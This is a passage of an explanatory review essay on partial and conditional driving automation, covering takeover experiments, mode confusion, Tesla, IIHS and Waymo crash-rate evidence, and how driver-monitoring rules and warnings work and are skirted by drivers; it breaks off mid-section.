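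Drivers can also respond to a request to take back control without knowing what is going on. After a request, Pipkorn's drivers looked towards the instrument display, put their hands on the wheel, switched the automation off and moved their feet to the pedals. The order and timing varied between drivers. Several kept glancing away from the road, partly because the request had drawn their eyes to the display. For up to 15 seconds after the request, they paid less attention to the road ahead than in manual driving.

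Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a later version of this research as showing that recovery takes "at least 15 seconds". "Up to 15 seconds" would allow most of the recovery to come earlier, while "at least" sets no upper limit. Either way, a car at 130 km/h covers about 540 metres in 15 seconds, and for some of that distance the driver is formally in control but still looking around less carefully than usual.

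None of the drivers who got only nine seconds' notice hit the obstacle, so they evidently didn't need to be fully back to normal to avoid something directly ahead. This fits what Glaser and colleagues found with their button. But before swerving, a driver also has to know whether a motorcyclist is coming up from behind in the next lane. A test with one obstacle and no other traffic can't show how many drivers would have checked.

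### Telling one mode from another

In a car with both Level 2 and Level 3 automation, a driver who responds well as either a supervisor or a passenger may still mistake which role applies. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, observed 16 people handling both levels on a busy highway in Gothenburg, at up to 80 km/h. Volvo supported the study and one of the researchers.

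The drivers were regular commuters who already used adaptive cruise control. They operated real Level 2 functions in a modified XC90, but Level 3 was simulated. When they switched it on, a hidden person in the back seat took over the driving, a technique called the Wizard-of-Oz method. Each driver made a return trip of about 45 minutes, with about eight minutes of Level 3 and four takeover requests in each direction. They used a different display on the way back.

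| Error | Times observed | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched Level 2 off by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Tried to start Level 3 where it was not available | 19 | 15 |
| Took hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Did not know the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

(The paper is inconsistent about the second row. Its table gives 15 drivers, while the text says that four drivers tried and that they did so repeatedly. Nineteen attempts by four people would fit "repeatedly" better.)

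The most worrying error was taking both hands off the wheel in Level 2, which required drivers to hold it. Five of the 16 drivers did this, although the researchers had explained the rule before they set off. In two of the 11 cases, their hands hovered near the wheel as if they were testing the car, much like the Tesla driver whom Banks and colleagues filmed. In the other nine, they let go completely. They may have believed they were in Level 3, or known they were in Level 2 but carried over a habit from Level 3.

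Kim and colleagues can't tell whether drivers didn't know which mode the car was in or knew and had stopped caring. The remedy depends on the answer, because a clearer display should help with the first problem but would do little for the second. Drivers had their hands off the wheel in four cases with the display that showed a large picture of hands on a wheel and in seven with the one that showed a small icon, so the picture may have helped a little.

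Switching between levels of automation may cause errors. Kim and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which drivers who alternated between partial (Level 2) and conditional (Level 3) automation made more mode errors than drivers who had only partial automation. If the same happens on the road, adding Level 3 to a car could make its Level 2 more dangerous, even if the Level 3 system worked perfectly.

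Accidental shut-offs are a smaller version of the same problem. Three drivers accidentally turned Level 2 off by touching a pedal, noticed only after a while, and didn't understand why it had happened. In a 2020 road study, drivers discovered the automation was off when the car failed to slow down, although the car had also made a sound. Drivers who find out this way can still avoid a crash if they have enough room left to brake.

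Other errors in the table did no harm, such as holding the wheel during Level 3 or pressing a button that does nothing. The three drivers who lost track of the mode after a takeover did so at their first request. The 16 drivers had eight requests each, for up to 128 takeovers, so this confusion was rare and seems to have worn off quickly. Two of the three had expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before, but it had switched to manual. That could be dangerous because nobody would be steering. There is no obvious rule for which mode should follow Level 3 that would suit everyone, because drivers in a survey cited by Kim and colleagues preferred to go straight to manual.

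The study had 16 participants, far too few to estimate how common any of these errors are. It also can't show what drivers would do in an emergency, because the researchers had told them, for safety, not to brake or steer in Level 3 and to take over only by holding down two buttons.

### Real roads, practice and experts

Results from real cars are in some ways more encouraging than those from simulators. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite research in which drivers responded to takeover requests faster on the road than in a simulator. Researchers avoid urgent situations in traffic, but that probably does not explain the difference, because drivers tend to respond more slowly when nothing is urgent.

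Practice also helps. In two studies from 2023, people responded faster over several rides, which is a fair answer to critics who reason from a driver's first encounter with automation. But these drivers were practising how to respond to a request, and every request reminded them that the car needed their help. Someone who supervises a Level 2 car for months without a failure is practising leaving the car alone. Practice could therefore help Level 3 drivers take over but make Level 2 drivers worse at noticing when they need to.

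Simulator studies had also suggested that people drive worse for a while after using automation, and that longer use makes the effect worse. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues tested this on a track with 17 drivers, who had to drive through a road-work zone, and compared 4 minutes of automation with 14. Across four track and road experiments, Pipkorn could not confirm the severe delays and poor driving seen in simulators. She suspects that both the setting and the assumptions about the automation explain the difference. Her systems prompted drivers to take over before trouble began, whereas the automation in many simulator studies performed less well.

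Some drivers stay alert even when they don't have to. Bazilinskyy and colleagues took eight professional driving assessors, who train driving examiners in the Netherlands, through real traffic jams. The assessors sat in the back of a Renault Espace with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road, while a hidden driver in front simulated a Level 3 system. The assessors kept checking mirrors and neighbouring lanes. They also took back control 43 times without being asked, often because they expected a problem.

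The researchers conclude that the line between Level 2 and Level 3 is blurred in practice, because these drivers supervised a system that didn't require it. But the drivers were expert assessors who had been told that their main task was to monitor the system and to take over whenever they thought it necessary. They also had to say what they were thinking throughout the drive, which would keep most people alert. One of the researchers, Marieke Martens, had argued in 2015 that Level 2 suited experts and not the public, and the vigilance of eight assessors is consistent with her argument.

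Among ordinary drivers, the better argument for the manufacturers is that 55 people in the Volvo experiment avoided the obstacle. They had sat through the same boring half hour as everyone else, and 25 of them trusted the car as much as those who crashed. These 25 tended to show surprise earlier than those who crashed, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the 25 had kept track of the car in front, while those who crashed had followed only the general situation. If researchers could find out what the 25 did differently, it might be possible to teach it or design for it.

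### Failures that come months apart

No experiment here reproduces the situation that worries critics most, in which a system fails for the first time after someone has used it for months. The drivers on Volvo's test track had 30 minutes to get used to the automation, and those in Gothenburg had about 16 minutes of Level 3 automation.

The 28 percent crash rate is therefore not an estimate of p for ordinary driving. It could be too low, because real owners have had far longer to come to trust their cars, but it could easily be too high, because the researchers chose a particularly severe failure and the car had no emergency braking. Many real failures, such as a slow drift towards the edge of the lane, give the driver more time.

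Even with a realistic failure, a low miss rate would be very hard to measure. Experimenters can properly surprise each driver only once, so they get one observation per person. To be 95 percent sure that drivers miss fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, they would have to test about 3,000 drivers, and every driver would have to catch the failure. If the true miss rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of all 3,000 catching it would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. An experiment with 76 drivers and no crashes would rule out only miss rates above about 4 percent, and a 4 percent rate would be far too high for a system that millions of people use. The same limit applies to the drivers who avoided every crash after a takeover request.

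These studies also don't cover motorway speeds. The test-track drivers went no faster than 70 km/h, the Gothenburg drivers no faster than 80, and the simulated Level 3 system in the Dutch traffic jams worked only up to 60. Carmakers are already testing Level 3 at about twice those speeds. Drivers don't look up or take the wheel any faster on a motorway, so the car has to detect a problem and alert the driver from much further away.

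Researchers also know little about how drivers take back control when they are tired or drunk, although they may be especially keen to let the car drive then. One of Pipkorn's test-track studies compared intoxicated and sober drivers in manual, assisted and automated driving, but it measured only where they looked, and they did not have to deal with an obstacle.

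## Whether cars with partial automation crash less often

Even if drivers supervise badly, a driver and the automation together could crash less often than a person driving alone. The critics' findings about attention would then matter much less.

To judge this, four arrangements have to be kept apart:

- a driver alone
- a driver with automatic emergency braking
- a driver supervising partial automation
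- a driverless car

Cars with partial automation usually have emergency braking too, so the fairest test is whether adding partial automation to a car that already has emergency braking makes it crash less often.

### How the mix of roads can mislead

Crash rates depend heavily on the type of road. In 2021, interstates carried 26 percent of the miles driven in the United States but had only 10 percent of the crashes (Cicchino, 2024, *Convenience or safety system?*). Their crash rate per mile was about a third of the rate on other roads. Drivers use most partial automation systems mainly on interstates and similar roads, so crash rates would be lower when the systems were in use even if they had no effect on safety.

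An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that people crash once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every million miles on other roads, and that a new system makes no difference on either. Drivers use it 90 percent of the time on motorways, while average driving is 30 percent motorway. The crashes per million miles are:

- with the system on: 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325, or one crash every 3.1 million miles
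- in average driving: 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.775, or one crash every 1.3 million miles

The system seems 2.4 times safer than average driving and has changed nothing.

Tesla's older reports had this problem. EVMagz reports that Tesla claimed one crash every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, compared with one every 702,000 miles nationally. Cicchino cites a 2024 paper by Goodall, who adjusted Tesla's Autopilot figures for the share of freeway driving and found that the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

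### Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving

Tesla now publishes more detail about Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, its Level 2 system for city streets and highways. The company claims one major collision every 5.3 million miles with FSD on, according to Electrek. Tesla counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reused. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives several figures for other driving, and the size of FSD's advantage depends on which one is used for comparison.

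| Compared with | Miles per major collision | FSD seems safer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| The average US driver | 660,000 | 8.0 |
| Teslas driven manually, without active safety features | 855,000 | 6.2 |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 |

The active safety features include automatic emergency braking, so the last row is the relevant one. Most of the eightfold advantage disappears in a comparison with a similar car.

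The figure for the average driver is also a poor match for Tesla's own. Tesla estimates it from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away, and counts every vehicle involved. A car with only minor damage can therefore count as having had a major collision, while a Tesla counts only if its own restraints deployed. Many crashes are never reported to the police, which biases the comparison the other way. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, called the November 2025 version of these claims "marketing puffery, and not a serious safety analysis".

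A better comparison is in Tesla's *Article 39*, data the company prepared for European regulators. It separates crashes by type of road. The table covers North America from January to October 2025, and the manual group consists of Teslas with active safety features.

| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual |
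|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |

Across all roads, the manual cars crashed 2.5 times as often per mile as the FSD cars. Some of that difference arises because the two groups drove on different mixes of roads. If the manual cars had driven the same miles on each type of road as the FSD cars, they would have had about 753 major collisions. The FSD cars had 382, so the ratio falls to 2.0.

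That is still a big difference, and it is based on 1.9 billion miles driven with FSD. It's the best crash-rate evidence the manufacturers have. It also measures the right thing, which is how often the driver and the automation crash as a pair, so it reflects the mistakes that drivers caught.

European figures also show a lower crash rate with FSD. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, reports 12 collisions in 102.1 million km with FSD between April and August 2026, against 627 in 1,295.7 million km of manual driving with active safety features. Tesla describes this as 4.1 times fewer crashes. Adjusting for the split between highways and other roads lowers the ratio to about 3.4. Because there were only 12 crashes with FSD, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 6.5, allowing for chance alone. The drivers also had FSD for less than five months, which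 may be too little time for them to become complacent.

Tesla's engineers drove about a million miles in Europe with FSD and nearly two million manually, with no collisions in either case, so the comparison doesn't show that FSD reduces collisions.

The North American figures are relevant to the fear that drivers relax as automation improves. On urban collectors (the busier local streets), the rate of major collisions with FSD fell by 43 percent from 2024 to 2025. If drivers became less attentive, the better software more than offset it there. On highways the rate rose by 17 percent, but there were only 29 such crashes in 2024, and the uncertainty ranges from a 21 percent fall to a 75 percent rise. Complacency would be most likely on highways, where drivers have the least to do, but it isn't yet possible to tell from the data whether it is happening there. The drivers also changed, because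 total FSD mileage grew about 4.5 times over the year.

### What could explain the rest of the gap

Tesla concedes that it can't adjust for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and Tesla warns them in the owner's manual that it can perform much worse in rain, snow, fog or low light. A driver who steers manually through a snowstorm, or switches FSD off before confusing roadworks, adds risky miles to the manual group.

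The manual group probably also includes older cars, because Tesla counts FSD miles only in cars with its Hardware 4 computer and describes no such limit for manual driving. Tesla doesn't adjust for drivers' ages either. Young drivers crash more often, so if fewer of them pay for FSD, the system will look safer than it is. Comparing the same drivers in the same cars, with FSD on and off, would remove both problems, but the results could still be skewed by when drivers choose to use FSD.

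Crashes that happen just after the driver takes over are also hard to classify. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the last five seconds. This includes crashes in which the driver grabs the wheel just before impact, and cases like George McGee's, in which the automation switched itself off at the last moment. But Pipkorn found that drivers on a test track paid less attention to the road than usual for up to 15 seconds after a takeover request. If a driver takes over from FSD, struggles to work out what is happening and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual. A few crashes misclassified this way could noticeably lower FSD's crash rate but would barely raise the manual rate, because manual driving covers so many more miles.

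Tesla's definitions also leave out many collisions with pedestrians. Tesla records a minor collision when an impact changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A two-tonne car that hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h loses only about 2 km/h, so the crash may not count unless it sets off a restraint. This affects both groups, so it doesn't favour FSD, but we can learn little from the figures about the people most at risk on city streets.

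Counting near misses does not avoid these problems. Tesla reports 74 to 84 percent fewer emergency-braking events with FSD than in manual driving, which may well reflect smoother driving. But if FSD and the emergency brakes rely on the same cameras, neither will respond to an obstacle the cameras miss, and the count will omit the most dangerous kind of failure.

FSD may still have a benefit. If it had none, confounders such as weather and driver age would have to account for a halving of the crash rate, which seems unlikely. Independent researchers can't check how much of the difference these confounders explain, because Tesla holds the data on individual trips.

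### Independent studies of older systems

Cicchino works for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. Her study used police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022, and covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017. The manufacturers supplied lists of each car's equipment. She counted only the crashes that partial automation might prevent (rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures), and adjusted for the driver's age and gender, the state and the model year.

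She also checked whether the results differed by type of road. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and BMW's Driving Assistant Plus are for motorways and similar limited-access roads, and drivers seldom use them on slow streets. If the systems prevent crashes, equipped cars should crash less often than unequipped cars on motorways and about as often on streets with limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less.

The table compares cars that had partial automation with cars that had only the matching crash-avoidance feature, either emergency braking or lane departure prevention. A ratio below 1 means fewer crashes with partial automation. The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

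| Crashes | Limited-access roads | Limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

Nissans equipped with ProPILOT Assist had about a quarter fewer of these crashes on motorways, but the reduction was at least as large on slow streets, where the system was mostly off. Something else about the cars or their owners must explain a good part of the motorway difference.

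Headlights are one possible explanation. The gap in lane departures on limited-access roads was widest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better headlights, according to IIHS (2024). In other IIHS research, headlights of that standard reduced single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15 percent.

Comparing motorways with slow streets does not establish that ProPILOT Assist made rear-end crashes on motorways more common. Dividing the motorway figure by the slow-street figure gives 0.74 / 0.57 = 1.3, a 30 percent increase, but the rough uncertainty interval runs from 0.8 to 2.0. Owners who pay for motorway assistance may also do more of their driving on motorways, which would produce the same pattern, and Cicchino had only each car's total mileage.

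Insurance claims show a similar pattern. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, studied the same models in 2021. Emergency braking with a collision warning cut claims for damage to other people's property by 8 percent on the Nissans and 13 percent on the BMWs. Adding partial automation did not significantly reduce these claims further on either make. BMWs that also had adaptive cruise control had 25 percent fewer of these claims, but those cars also had a better version of emergency braking, so the cruise control may not have caused the reduction. Cicchino also cites a 2022 study of General Motors vehicles, which found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between cars with and without Super Cruise, a hands-free system.

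These null results are weaker than they look, because nobody knew when the systems were on. In a field test of Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers used it for an average of 8 to 20 percent of their motorway miles, depending on the version. Suppose drivers use a system for 20 percent of their motorway miles. If it halves the crash rate while it is on, motorway crashes fall by only 10 percent, which a study of this size would probably miss. If it instead raises the crash rate by half while it is on, motorway crashes rise by 10 percent, and the BMW result can't rule that out either.

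Even a perfect motorway system could prevent only a small share of crashes. Rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures on interstates made up only 6 percent of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021. If drivers used the system half the time, it would prevent 3 percent of all crashes, and fewer in cars that already had emergency braking. FSD could do more because it also works in cities.

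The cars in these studies are old, and the automation in a 2017 BMW has little in common with FSD in 2026. The results are good evidence that early motorway systems did not greatly raise or lower the crash rate. They don't contradict Tesla's figures, but they show how easily the effects of a car's other equipment and its owner's habits can be mistaken for a benefit of automation.

### What emergency braking achieves

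The evidence for emergency braking is much better. In Cicchino's study, Rogues with emergency braking and a collision warning had 49 percent fewer rear-end crashes on limited-access roads than Rogues with neither. Studies covering several carmakers found almost the same reduction on all roads. Drivers usually leave these features on, so researchers don't have to guess when they were in use.

HLDI (2025) compared bundles of features on Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023. The simplest bundle, emergency braking with a collision warning, cut property damage claims by 13 percent and bodily injury claims by 9 percent, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The fullest bundle, which added features such as adaptive cruise control, pedestrian detection and emergency braking in reverse, cut them by 39 and 21 percent, though the injury result was not statistically significant. Much of the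 extra benefit probably has little to do with dangerous crashes. Low-speed bumps in car parks make up the bulk of claims, and braking in reverse prevents many of them, according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features*.

These results favour Stanton's proposal to let the person drive and have the machine intervene. Drivers can get most of the proven benefit without handing over the steering, so a manufacturer who defends partial automation on safety grounds has to show that it adds further benefit. WDBO reports that Jennifer Homendy of the NTSB drew the same contrast at the March 2026 hearing, saying that automatic braking had proven effective at reducing traffic deaths.

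### Cars without a driver

Driverless cars have the lowest crash rates of the four arrangements, at least when the robotaxi company Waymo runs them. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers counted only crashes a person would typically report to the police.

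Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo has dealt with the road-mix problem better than Tesla. Its benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people never report to the police. An earlier, peer-reviewed version covering 56.7 million miles appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the paper found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected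 serious injuries and 96 percent fewer at intersections.

By June 2026, injury crashes with another vehicle at intersections were down by 96 percent, but front-to-rear crashes by only 48 percent. This difference is believable because a robotaxi can avoid running red lights but can do little to prevent another driver from hitting it from behind.

The human benchmark includes old cars and drunk drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober person in a new car with emergency braking. Waymo also hasn't driven far enough to prove much about deaths. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) gives the national rate for 2025 as 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, about three deaths would be expected if humans drove the distance Waymo has covered, too few for a reliable comparison.

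Removing the driver is not enough to make a car safe. Fortune (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. That is four times as high as the rate Tesla gives for an average driver, one minor collision every 229,000 miles, but the comparison is unfair to the robotaxis because companies must report much lighter contacts than Tesla counts as minor collisions. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported crashes with vehicles or objects, the impact changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. Still, Tesla's 14 crashes are no evidence of a safety record like Waymo's.

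Waymo's results therefore don't show that partial automation is safe. Its cars have to handle every failure without a driver's help, while a Level 2 car can go on sale with failures its maker expects the driver to catch. Waymo's results do strengthen the argument for skipping partial automation and going directly to driverless cars.

### What US crash reports leave out

NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. According to Mondaq, a crash involving a Level 2 car must be reported if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash and, for example, someone died, someone went to hospital, or the crash involved a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. Tesla uses a five-second window in its own data, so the same crash can count as an automation crash in the federal data and a manual one in Tesla's.

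The order doesn't require standardised reports of how many miles the cars have driven. Without mileage, a long list of crashes might mean that a system is dangerous or only that many people use it. IIHS has asked NHTSA to collect mileage and to align the data more closely with other crash records. NHTSA issued the order to find possible defects, and a list of crashes can be enough for that purpose.

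Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. A manufacturer can report only the crashes it hears about, so cars that automatically send it crash data will appear in the records more often than cars that don't. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025, no longer requires companies to report automated-vehicle crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, according to the Automotive Service Association. A fall in reported crashes after that date may reflect only the new threshold.

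Some of what companies do report is redacted from the public federal records, which limits what outsiders can learn from them, according to Hill and Parkinson (2026) in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. Police reports can't supply the missing information, because the ones Cicchino used did not show whether the automation was on, and IIHS announced in August 2026 that officers usually fail to note when a driver was using a phone.

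## Whether driver monitoring keeps people attentive

When critics say that drivers will stop watching the road, carmakers often point to their driver monitoring systems. Ford gave this answer about BlueCruise, which uses a camera to track the driver's eyes. A monitoring system that works lowers p, the chance that the driver misses a failure, without changing the automation. To work, it has to detect when the driver has stopped paying attention, and its warnings have to keep the driver attentive for more than a few seconds.

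### What the sensors measure

The simplest systems check for the driver's hands on the steering wheel. A torque sensor measures how hard the driver turns the wheel, so it doesn't register a hand that is just resting there. A touch sensor in the rim detects the hand even when it is resting. Neither sensor detects where the driver is looking, and a driver can hold the wheel in one hand and a phone in the other.

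A camera-based monitoring system films the driver's face and estimates which way the head and eyes point. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, distinguishes two ways of looking away in its draft *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2024). In an "owl" movement the driver turns the head and the eyes follow, while in a "lizard" movement only the eyes move. A system that tracks only the head will miss lizard movements, which include many glances at a phone held near the steering wheel.

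Under the protocol, the camera has to work by day and night, including on drivers with beards or face masks. If dark sunglasses let through less than 15 percent of the light that the camera uses, the car is allowed to stop monitoring, provided it tells the driver within ten seconds.

### How a car turns glances into warnings

The software needs a rule for when looking away counts as inattention. The main international rule for Level 2 cars is the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). Above 10 km/h, the car must warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds from everything relevant to driving. The manufacturer lists the relevant areas but cannot include the dashboard or the instrument panel.

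The warnings get stronger if the driver doesn't look up. This table gives the latest time for each step and how far a car travels in that time at 130 km/h.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 s | Intensify the request, with sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take over the steering, or the steering and speed | 469 m |
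| 18 s | Treat the driver as unavailable and begin bringing the car to a stop | 650 m |

A separate sequence of warnings applies to hands. The car must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds without hands on it, or ten if the camera shows that the driver is watching the road. It must add sound or vibration ten seconds later. The previous UN rules let a car go a full minute with nobody holding the wheel before the automation switched off, and did not require any check on the driver's eyes (Mütze, 2024, *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*).

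Mütze works for the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, and thinks five seconds is still too long. He cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. That figure may not apply to partial automation. Looking away for two seconds is probably less dangerous while the car is steering well than in manual driving, but it could be just as dangerous if the automation fails during them.

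No plausible warning threshold would help with a sudden failure. The drivers on Volvo's test track had roughly three seconds to respond after the car in front swerved away. Someone who looked down just before that would not have got a warning in time, because the monitor tracks the driver and can't detect the failure. Monitoring has to help before the failure, by making long looks away rare.

Short looks away from the road can add up without triggering a warning. For example, a driver on a motorway might read messages on a phone in their lap by repeatedly looking down for 2.5 seconds and up for 1 second.

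Under the five-second rule, a look at the road as short as 200 milliseconds can count as renewed attention and reset the timer to zero. If a driver repeatedly looks at a phone for 2.5 seconds and then at the road for one second, the timer never reaches five seconds, although the driver is looking at the phone 71 percent of the time.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) sets a separate European Union rule for distraction warnings. At 50 km/h or more, a car must warn a driver who looks down for 3.5 seconds. The timer must ignore very brief looks up, but the manufacturer decides how brief. Unless the manufacturer sets that limit above one second, a driver who looks up for a second before the 3.5 seconds run out restarts the timer and gets no warning under this rule either.

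Euro NCAP's protocol also has a limit for single looks, of three to four seconds, but it counts a driver as distracted too when shorter looks away add up to 10 seconds within any 30. If a driver looks at the phone for 2.5 seconds at a time, with one second between looks, the total reaches 10 seconds at the end of the fourth look. The car should warn the driver then, 13 seconds after the first look began.

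A driver who reads more slowly, looking down for 2.9 seconds once every 10 seconds, would pass even this test, because no single look lasts three seconds and the looks total only 8.7 seconds in any 30. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 105 metres during each look.

UNECE anticipated part of the problem and requires manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short looks away, such as making the driver look back at the road for longer or warning them immediately. If a car required a two-second look at the road, the driver in the first example would never reset the timer and would get a warning after five seconds. But the regulation gives no figure for this longer look, so two approved cars could treat the same driver very differently.

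### Looking without attending

According to UNECE's regulation, monitoring systems are "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". A driver absorbed in thought may face straight ahead for minutes. On Volvo's test track, nearly all the drivers who crashed were looking at the road.

Judging attention by gaze can also make an attentive driver seem inattentive, since someone about to change lanes has to look away from the road ahead. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, draw on a theory under which drivers are attentive if they sample enough information from their surroundings for the demands of the driving task, even if they are drowsy or doing something else as well. A three-second look at the radio might be harmless on an empty straight road and far too long in roadworks, but a fixed time limit treats both the same. A better rule would need an estimate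 of how demanding the road is, and Halin and colleagues say it is still an open question how to calculate one usefully.

Cameras can detect some drowsiness by tracking the driver's eyelids. Euro NCAP defines closing the eyes for one to two seconds as a microsleep and for three seconds or more as sleep. It also rewards cars that detect drowsiness before the driver's eyes close for that long, which is harder because a sleepy driver may still be looking at the road.

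Drunkenness is even harder to detect, because a drunk driver can watch the road and still respond too slowly or badly. The protocol gives points for detecting alcohol or drugs, and lets the car compare the driver with a baseline of that person's safe driving on earlier trips. This comparison makes sense when the person is driving, but when the automation is steering and controlling the speed, the car has much less of the person's own driving to compare, and so less evidence that the driver is unfit. People may also be keenest to use partial automation when they are unfit to drive.

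### What drivers learn from the warnings

The best field evidence comes from two studies by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab, described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). In one, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot checked attention only through a torque sensor. If the sensor did not detect the driver's hands, the car displayed a reminder and a flashing blue light, then sounded alarms. As a last resort, it slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

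The volunteers drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They responded within about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. By one measure the alerts worked very well, since only 72 of them, or 2 percent, went beyond the first reminder.

The drivers were also learning to keep reminders from escalating. Between the first week and the fourth, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 percent while the rate of escalations fell by 64 percent. If both rates are per mile, the share of reminders that escalated fell by about 71 percent (0.36 / 1.26 = 0.29). A manufacturer that counted only escalations would think its drivers had become much more attentive.

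Drivers became less attentive as the month went on. They looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often between ten seconds before each alert and ten seconds after it. They also let go of the wheel again sooner once the alert stopped.

The average reminder got about half a second shorter after the first week. If it fell from roughly 3 seconds to 2.5, then with 26% more reminders per mile, the time per mile that drivers spent with a reminder on the screen rose only about 5% (1.26 × 2.5 / 3 = 1.05). IIHS finds the effect on safety hard to judge because longer lapses are more dangerous, but short ones can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use.

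A few drivers hardly responded to the alerts. Sixteen of the 72 escalations ended in a lock-out, and one person accounted for 12 of those. George McGee, who was locked out 23 times in three months before the Florida crash, seems to have been a similar driver. Lock-outs that end with the trip do little to stop such people. UNECE's regulation requires a lock-out only after the car has more than once begun to treat the driver as unavailable, and allows the lock-out to end when the driver next starts the car.

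In the other study, 29 people drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist for four weeks each. They all had to keep their hands on the wheel. Researchers compared how often they ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices on highways with the system on and with it off.

The volunteers did these things more often with Pilot Assist on. Tesla's argument that people used phones at the wheel long before Autopilot leaves out this comparison between driving with and without the automation. Some of the difference may be because drivers saved both the automation and their phones for easy stretches of road. But that doesn't explain why some of them became more distracted during the month.

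Volvo updated the car's software twice during the project, so the volunteers fall into three groups. The first two groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group, the only one to have the improved attention reminders, showed no such rise, which might seem like a success for the reminders. However, that group was distracted more than 30 percent of the time throughout. The researchers had also begun recruiting only people who drove a lot on highways, and they could not attribute the differences between groups to the software. (An article by Motor1, *IIHS: Drivers 'More Likely To Multitask' When Using Advanced Driving Assists*, reported "30 percent more" distraction with the systems on, but the 30 percent was a share of driving time in one group.)

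Neither study tested an alert that depends on gaze. Such an alert should work better than a torque sensor, which drivers can most easily satisfy by nudging the wheel, because the easiest way to stop a gaze alert is to look at the road. The MEDIATOR project tested gaze warnings on the road, and distraction fell slightly in one test but not in another. Drivers could also learn to time their glances at the road, as the Tesla drivers timed their nudges, and end up with a pattern much like the phone reader's.

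Some drivers also deliberately deceive monitoring systems, which Mütze says is possible with both wheel sensors and cameras.

### Estimating the driver's state from several signals

Gaze gives little direct evidence of whether a driver trusts the car too much, so some researchers are also trying to estimate what drivers think of the automation. In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) estimate a driver's trust, perceived risk and mental workload from whether the driver is using the automation and from occasional ratings the driver gives.

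Each of the three states is a number from 0 to 1. The model predicts the next moment from the present one:

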